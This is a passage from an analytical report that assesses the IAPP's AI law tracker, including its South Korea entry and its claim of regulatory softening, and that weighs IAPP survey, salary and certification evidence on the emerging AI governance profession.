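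South Korea's entry, by contrast, is broadly right but leaves out the new law's dates. In August 2023 the country had no AI-specific law but was preparing a comprehensive bill. The January 2026 entry describes the resulting AI Basic Act, with its rules on transparency, labels for AI-generated output and high-risk systems, and compares it with the EU's AI Act. It labels eight older statutes "in force" but gives the new one no status label or date. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the National Assembly passed the law on 26 December 2024 and it took effect on 22 January 2026, the same month as the edition. The entry also omits the maximum fine, which the Future of Privacy Forum put at 30 million won, or about $21,000. A large company deciding how urgently to comply would look up the fine and the starting date first.

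These two entries, out of 29, were chosen because both countries passed major laws between editions. Entries on countries with less new legislation may have fewer errors, but people consult a tracker to learn about new laws.

### Have governments tempered regulation?

Simpson gave the IAPP's reading of the trend in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker: Highlights and takeaways*. He called the EU's AI Act of 2024 a "high-water mark" for comprehensive legislation and wrote that governments had since begun to temper limits on AI in the name of competition and innovation. The tracker's page dates the article to February 2026, but its latest examples come from the first half of 2025, so the reading is probably some months older.

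Among his examples, Japan's law and talk in the EU of pausing part of the AI Act fit the trend. But South Korea's law strengthened safety and transparency requirements, and China's new labelling rules generally required service providers to mark AI-generated content.

Later events are just as mixed. In late 2025 the EU institutions received proposals to defer the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and to give providers of general-purpose models more time to complete their paperwork. Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) described the proposals as welcome news for companies but not guaranteed to become law. South Korea brought its AI law into force on schedule in January 2026 but immediately softened its enforcement. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported a grace period of at least a year for fines, with investigations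 only in exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Policy Tracker* describes as a voluntary, non-binding pact with executives from six leading AI developers.

In Vietnam, by contrast, the National Assembly adopted an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. Aw, Pham and O'Leary found in *Vietnam's AI law now in force* that the law draws on the EU's AI Act and increases state oversight of emerging technologies. On 30 April, the prime minister signed a decree to implement the law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning data protection regulation in Decree No. 2026/ND-CP* (2026). Illinois also has a law regulating frontier models.

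Simpson was right about a softening, but it has mostly affected deadlines and enforcement, and governments have kept passing AI laws. The tracker doesn't show which tendency is stronger, because none of its four columns records how demanding a duty is or whether anyone enforces it.

### The companion articles

The IAPP publishes longer accounts of some of the same jurisdictions in a separate series. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024) covered Canada, the EU, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAPP called these five a "small but important snapshot" of approaches in key markets. The 2025 series, released in late August, added Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, for a total of eleven.

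These articles have room for history and legal detail that would not fit in a table cell, and local specialists write some of them. Choi, Ko and colleagues, who wrote the South Korean article, are a lawyer at Covington & Burling and three at the Korean firm Lee & Ko. They know the law far better than an IAPP fellow in New Hampshire could. Their firms also advise companies that have to comply with it, which may influence how burdensome an article says a rule is.

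The software vendor OneTrust co-sponsored the first series, and the technology services company HCLTech co-sponsored the second. There is no sign that either company shaped the text. AI law is complicated, but both companies, like the IAPP, stand to gain when readers see it that way.

### Who reads the tracker and who can check it

The tracker is shared well beyond the IAPP's members. The law firm Skadden hosts a copy of the August 2023 edition, and Masaryk University in the Czech Republic includes the January 2024 edition in its law course materials. OODA Loop's *Tracking Global AI Legislation, Policies and Strategies* recommended it to businesses alongside the OECD's resources. A post on Futurium, a European Commission platform for online discussion, contains only the IAPP's own introduction and a link, so it doesn't show that the Commission relies on the tracker.

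Copies like these also go out of date. Skadden's still lists Japan and South Korea as having no AI law. The PDFs direct readers to the IAPP's website for the latest version, but only members can see the chart there.

The membership wall matters more for this tracker than it would for one that relied on a team of specialists. The IAPP relies on readers to report omissions, but a Kenyan academic or an official in Tokyo who isn't a member can't read the entry on their own country. Most of the people who can are privacy and compliance staff, who are more likely to notice a missing deadline than a misread provision of a foreign statute. South Korea's entry also sends readers for the "full analysis" to *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, by the Korean law professor Choi, which is behind the same wall.

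Although access to the tracker is restricted, anyone with the direct address can open the PDF of the January 2026 edition, so an outsider can compare its entry on Japan with the Act. In South Korea's entry, a link to a Reuters story about a government ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek carries a tag identifying ChatGPT as the referrer. Whoever supplied the link probably found the story through ChatGPT. This is an ordinary way to search and isn't evidence that a chatbot wrote the entry, but it is one more reason to want the entries open to checking.

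The nearest alternative is the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a filterable repository of initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its public entries show who added them and when. The OECD's entry for Japan's law, *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026), lists a national contact point as the source and says an OECD analyst updated it, both on 25 June 2026. That was more than a year after the law passed, so the Navigator isn't necessarily faster than the IAPP.

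Governments also have a reason to describe their own policies favorably, while an IAPP researcher has more freedom to call a law weak. The Navigator is no better for counting, because it lists Japan's Act twice. It does have broader coverage and shows where each entry came from. The IAPP's tracker is better at placing an AI law alongside the privacy statutes and regulators that a company already deals with, which is probably why most IAPP members would use it.

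## What surveys, job descriptions and certification show about the AI governance profession

Most of the IAPP's evidence about the people who apply AI laws comes from its own members. Its surveys are useful evidence of what AI has added to privacy departments' work, but weaker evidence about companies in general. The association also sells training and certification to the workforce it measures, so it matters who answered each survey and what they were asked.

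### Who answers the surveys

Two surveys from 2023 produced the first figures. The association used one, conducted with FTI Consulting, to explain why AI governance belonged with privacy. In the other, conducted with the accounting firm EY, 60% of organisations either had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year. Because that figure combines the two groups, it doesn't show how many organisations already had one.

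The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, written with the software vendor Credo AI, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories and on case studies supplied by seven companies. Respondents answered in spring 2024, a year before publication, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. The share was close to 90% among organisations that already used AI and 30% among those that did not.

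The IAPP suggested that the 30% might be putting governance in place before adopting AI. It also rightly warned that the data could not show which came first, since the survey was taken at a single moment.

The report doesn't explain how the IAPP found its respondents, but accounts of the later surveys do. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) says the association sent 74 questions to its global membership between April and June 2025. Just over 600 people replied, less than 1% of the members. The next year, in *Digital governance in 2026*, LaLonde (2026) made an open appeal for participants and told them the results would help guide policy and benchmark their budgets.

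People who choose to answer 74 questions about AI governance probably work for organisations that do some of it, since someone whose employer has ignored AI has little to report and less reason to finish the survey. This would inflate the 77% figure by an unknown amount. The IAPP also presents individuals' answers as facts about organisations, so two colleagues at the same bank could count as two organisations.

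Cisco (2026) studied data and privacy differently, using a double-blind survey of more than 5,200 professionals in 12 markets. In market research, double-blind usually means that respondents don't know who is paying for the survey and the sponsor doesn't know who they are. Cisco also has products to sell, but its respondents weren't members who might feel loyal to it.

Self-reporting is most problematic in the profession report's advice about who should lead AI governance. Where the privacy department led, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, compared with 52% overall and 36% where the IT department led. The IAPP concluded that the privacy department was likely one of the better choices. But the Act had not yet entered into force, so respondents were predicting compliance, and many privacy officers were presumably rating their own departments.

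Arrows mark statistically significant differences at the 95% confidence level, but one table has about 270 cells, so chance alone could produce a dozen or so arrows there. A significance test also can't correct for who chose to take part.

### How much hiring the figures show

The profession report puts the share of respondents who named a shortage of qualified AI professionals at 23.5% in the text and 31% in a chart. These may be the same result with different denominators, since 23.5% of all respondents is about 31% of the 77% who were working on AI governance. The IAPP doesn't explain the difference. Either way, respondents named the shortage less often than a poor understanding of AI or a poor understanding of the organisation's compliance duties, each named by 49% in the same chart.

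The report claims that only 10 of 671 organisations would need no additional AI governance staff in the next twelve months. Training Camp, which sells a two-day preparation course, repeats the claim in *AIGP Certification Cost, Salary, and Who Should Get It*. However, the chart on staffing needs gives an average of 9.8 people whom organisations expected "to task" with AI governance. These could include existing employees, so the organisations may have needed people to do the work without needing to hire.

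Only 8% of respondents said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional. The IAPP saw no sign that teams would grow significantly in 2025. But in 2023 its chief executive, J. Trevor Hughes, had written that employers would soon demand hundreds of thousands of these professionals, according to Training Camp.

ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, risk and security, offers a partial check. Its AI Pulse Poll surveyed more than 3,400 people (ISACA, 2026). The European fieldwork took place in February, almost two years after the IAPP's survey (ISACA, 2026).

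| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP and EY, 2023 | A dedicated AI governance function, or one likely within a year | 60% |
| IAPP, spring 2024 | Currently working on AI governance | 77% |
| IAPP, spring 2024 | An AI governance committee | 39% |
| IAPP, spring 2024 | Currently recruiting an AI governance professional | 8% |
| ISACA, 2026 | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
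| ISACA, 2026 | A limited AI policy | 30% |

The 77% and the 38% are compatible, because a company drafting its first AI policy is already working on AI governance but has no comprehensive policy yet. ISACA's 38% had risen from 28% in 2025, which suggests that companies were still writing basic rules while the IAPP was describing mature programmes.

The two associations' surveys also differ on who is in charge. In the IAPP's survey, privacy and legal departments each led AI governance in 22% of organisations, ahead of IT at 17%. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 28% of respondents named the board or executives as responsible for harm from AI, 18% named the chief information or technology officer and 13% the security chief, while 20% didn't know. The questions differ, since a department can run AI governance without being responsible for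 harm, but respondents may also tend to see their own part of the company as responsible.

Many privacy departments may be taking on AI work without gaining staff. In the IAPP's survey, 57% of respondents had expected privacy departments to become more involved in AI governance. In a separate survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, ISACA (2026) found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, though some of that drop could come from a change in who answered.

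The IAPP's newest figures come from *Navigate* (2026), for which nearly 600 people each chose the three most important risks to digital governance from a list of 22. The most common choice, at 24%, was that politicians and policy-makers would give governance and compliance a lower priority, and 20% chose a lack of budget and resources. Respondents were far from agreeing on one main threat, since an even spread of choices would have given each risk about 14%.

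### What AI governance work pays

More than 1,600 people in over 60 countries took the IAPP's salary survey in March and April 2025. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) gives a median salary of $169,700 for people who worked in both privacy and AI governance, $151,800 for those in AI governance alone and $123,000 for those in privacy alone. Technical AI governance staff in the technology sector had a median of $221,000.

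The gap of nearly $47,000 doesn't show how much more a privacy officer would earn by taking on AI work. Employers may give that work to senior people who already earn more, and medians from 60 countries also reflect where people live.

The same problem affects the figures on certification. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certification, which leaves at most about 370 people without one. Training Camp, citing this survey, reports that holders of the AIGP, the association's AI governance certification, earned 26% more than people with no certifications. Kanthasamy and Jones caution that their results don't necessarily prove cause and effect, but they call it reasonable to conclude that employees with more qualifications tend to be more valuable to their organisations. However, the survey measured pay, and the same gap would appear if well-paid people were more likely to have employers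 that cover exam fees.

### The AI Governance Skills Framework

Job descriptions can show what employers want without relying on members' opinions of their own work. From January to July 2026, the IAPP collected public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work, from several regions and industries. It combined them with its own surveys from 2023 to 2026 and research by outside bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Casovan introduced the result in *AI Governance Skills Framework* on 30 September. It sorts AI governance work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance.

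The framework has one part on executive functions, for the leaders who oversee AI governance and answer for it, and another with professional profiles for the people who carry out the work. The IAPP described the roles using a template that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, developed for cybersecurity jobs. Casovan hopes shared terms will help organisations avoid duplicating work, since product, legal, engineering and policy teams often have overlapping duties.

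Her account of the method doesn't give the number of job profiles, so readers can't judge how common each type of work is. The selection rule also misses people who do the work under another name, such as a bank's model-risk analyst whose job description never mentions AI governance. Job profiles also describe the candidates employers hope to find, and such candidates may not exist.

SFIA, which maintains a general skills framework for digital work, disputes the need for a separate classification. It treats governance, risk management, quality assurance, compliance and ethics as established skills, and warns against fragmented, AI-specific taxonomies. Under its approach, an employer would use the existing skill descriptions and specify a level of responsibility, from contributing to governance at level 4 to shaping an organisation's strategy at levels 6 and 7.

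Casovan's own findings partly support SFIA, because she found that AI governance is spread across many roles rather than being a single job. But a company advertising for someone to test a hiring system for bias needs more detail than "quality assurance", and a specialised profile could help with that.

The IAPP also has competition in defining AI jobs. A March draft from the European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC (2026), already matches AI role profiles to the e-Competence Framework, a European standard for digital skills. Casovan hopes to do the same in a future version but thinks the market has to mature first. The European draft covers AI professionals in general, so it could coexist with the IAPP's work, though employers would then have two sets of job titles.

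### What the AIGP certifies

The AIGP exam went on sale on 2 April 2024, and the first candidates sat it in person two days later at the IAPP's Washington summit. Over 4,000 people had already signed up for the training, according to IAPP (2024). The IAPP had earlier published a syllabus for what it called an "emerging" profession and planned to review the syllabus every six months.

The current syllabus has four parts: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of AI development, and the governance of its deployment and use. The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, some of them tied to case studies. Only 85 count towards the score, according to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page. The sample questions in the IAPP's *Certified AI Governance Professional* (2026) study guide include one on the main purpose of an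 AI impact assessment and one on which three measures to track once a model is in use. The guide recommends at least 30 hours of study.

Candidates need no degree or experience, according to Training Camp. The exam cost $649 for members and $799 for others when Training Camp checked in November 2026, the same as at its launch. Members and non-members both pay about $2,240 in total for the exam, the official online course, and either two years' membership or the non-member maintenance fee.

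The exam tests whether someone knows what an impact assessment is for, not whether they can do a good one or persuade a product manager to delay a launch because of it. Multiple-choice exams normally have this limit, but the IAPP said in its launch announcement that the credential shows that a person "can ensure safety and trust" in AI development and deployment.

The AIGP also lacks the outside accreditation that the IAPP's main privacy credentials have. The IAPP's *Certification* page lists four credentials accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board under an international standard for certifying people, but the AIGP isn't among them. On its *ANAB Accreditation* page, the IAPP describes accreditation as a sign of high standards and verified quality. The AIGP exam is new and may not have been through the process yet, and accreditation wouldn't prove that holders do better work.

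It is unclear how many people hold the AIGP. The 4,000 people in the launch announcement had signed up for training before anyone could sit the exam, and some may never have taken the exam.

Evidence that employers want the credential is also thin. In the profession report, Heather Domin, head of responsible AI at HCLTech, says that the AIGP "stands out when recruiting new staff". She holds it herself, and her employer has co-sponsored an IAPP series. Her view may be common among recruiters, but one executive's opinion isn't enough to show that. Neither the salary data nor the profession report tests whether AIGP holders govern AI better than other people. A proper test would compare their work, for example by having outside auditors assess the same systems after certified and uncertified staff had reviewed them.

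### Did the IAPP shape the profession?

Privacy staff were already taking on AI governance work before the IAPP opened its AI Governance Center in May 2023, as the association's own case studies show. At the staffing company Randstad, the legal and data protection department identified the legal implications of more advanced AI in 2018 and helped write a set of AI principles in 2019. Mastercard merged the work of its privacy and data strategy teams into a central AI governance programme in 2022, after the two teams had worked together for almost five years.

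The association may still have had an indirect influence, because it had spent two decades training privacy professionals. Mastercard's chief privacy officer, Caroline Louveaux, holds two of its privacy credentials. But people also entered AI governance from other fields. Cohere, which develops AI models, runs its governance through a machine-learning team that includes safety and security specialists as well as lawyers.

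The spread of AI explains much of the demand. Organisations that used AI were about three times as likely to be working on its governance as those that did not, and companies would have had to manage AI's risks no matter who trained their staff. In the infographic for the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025), 87% of respondents named reputation as a motive for their digital governance more broadly, and 79% named consumer expectations. The infographic deals with deregulation, so it may understate how much the law matters.

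The AI Act gave companies in its scope another reason to act and helped shape the certification. In February 2026 the IAPP expanded the exam's section on AI legislation because governments had passed laws besides the EU's.

The IAPP more plausibly influenced the vocabulary and training of people who were entering the field anyway. Thousands of them signed up to learn from one syllabus, which companies such as Training Camp now teach. ISACA has since launched three AI credentials of its own, the first in May 2025, though it may have been copying the IAPP or responding to the same demand. The Skills Framework is too recent to have had much influence, and it is based on jobs that employers had already advertised.

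One objection to relying on the IAPP for this evidence is that it has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells a qualification while reporting that qualified people are in short supply and that people with qualifications earn more. The IAPP's *What makes an AI governance professional* describes Casovan's center as helping to inform the training and certification, with a textbook on the way. Casovan also drafted the framework that defines the profession.

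In its defence, the IAPP publishes sample sizes and caveats, along with results that don't help it sell training and certification. In the profession report, only 13% of respondents named a lack of professional training or certification as an obstacle to AI governance, while 32% named budgets. The IAPP took advice on the Skills Framework from ENISA, the World Anti-Doping Agency and other outside experts.

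That is a good answer to any suggestion that the IAPP invents demand, but a weaker one to the charge of overselling, because advisers who comment on a draft aren't independent auditors, and the center's advisory board includes the founder of Credo AI. The profession report's executive summary opens by claiming that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations", but the survey measured confidence, budgets and reported difficulties, not whether governance prevented harm or saved money.

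ISACA has the same conflict of interest, and its announcement of gaps in AI policy and training ends with a promotion for its own courses and credentials. Members of either association would learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on their own survey answers. The IAPP, for example, could count how many employers ask for the AIGP in the job profiles it collected in 2026.
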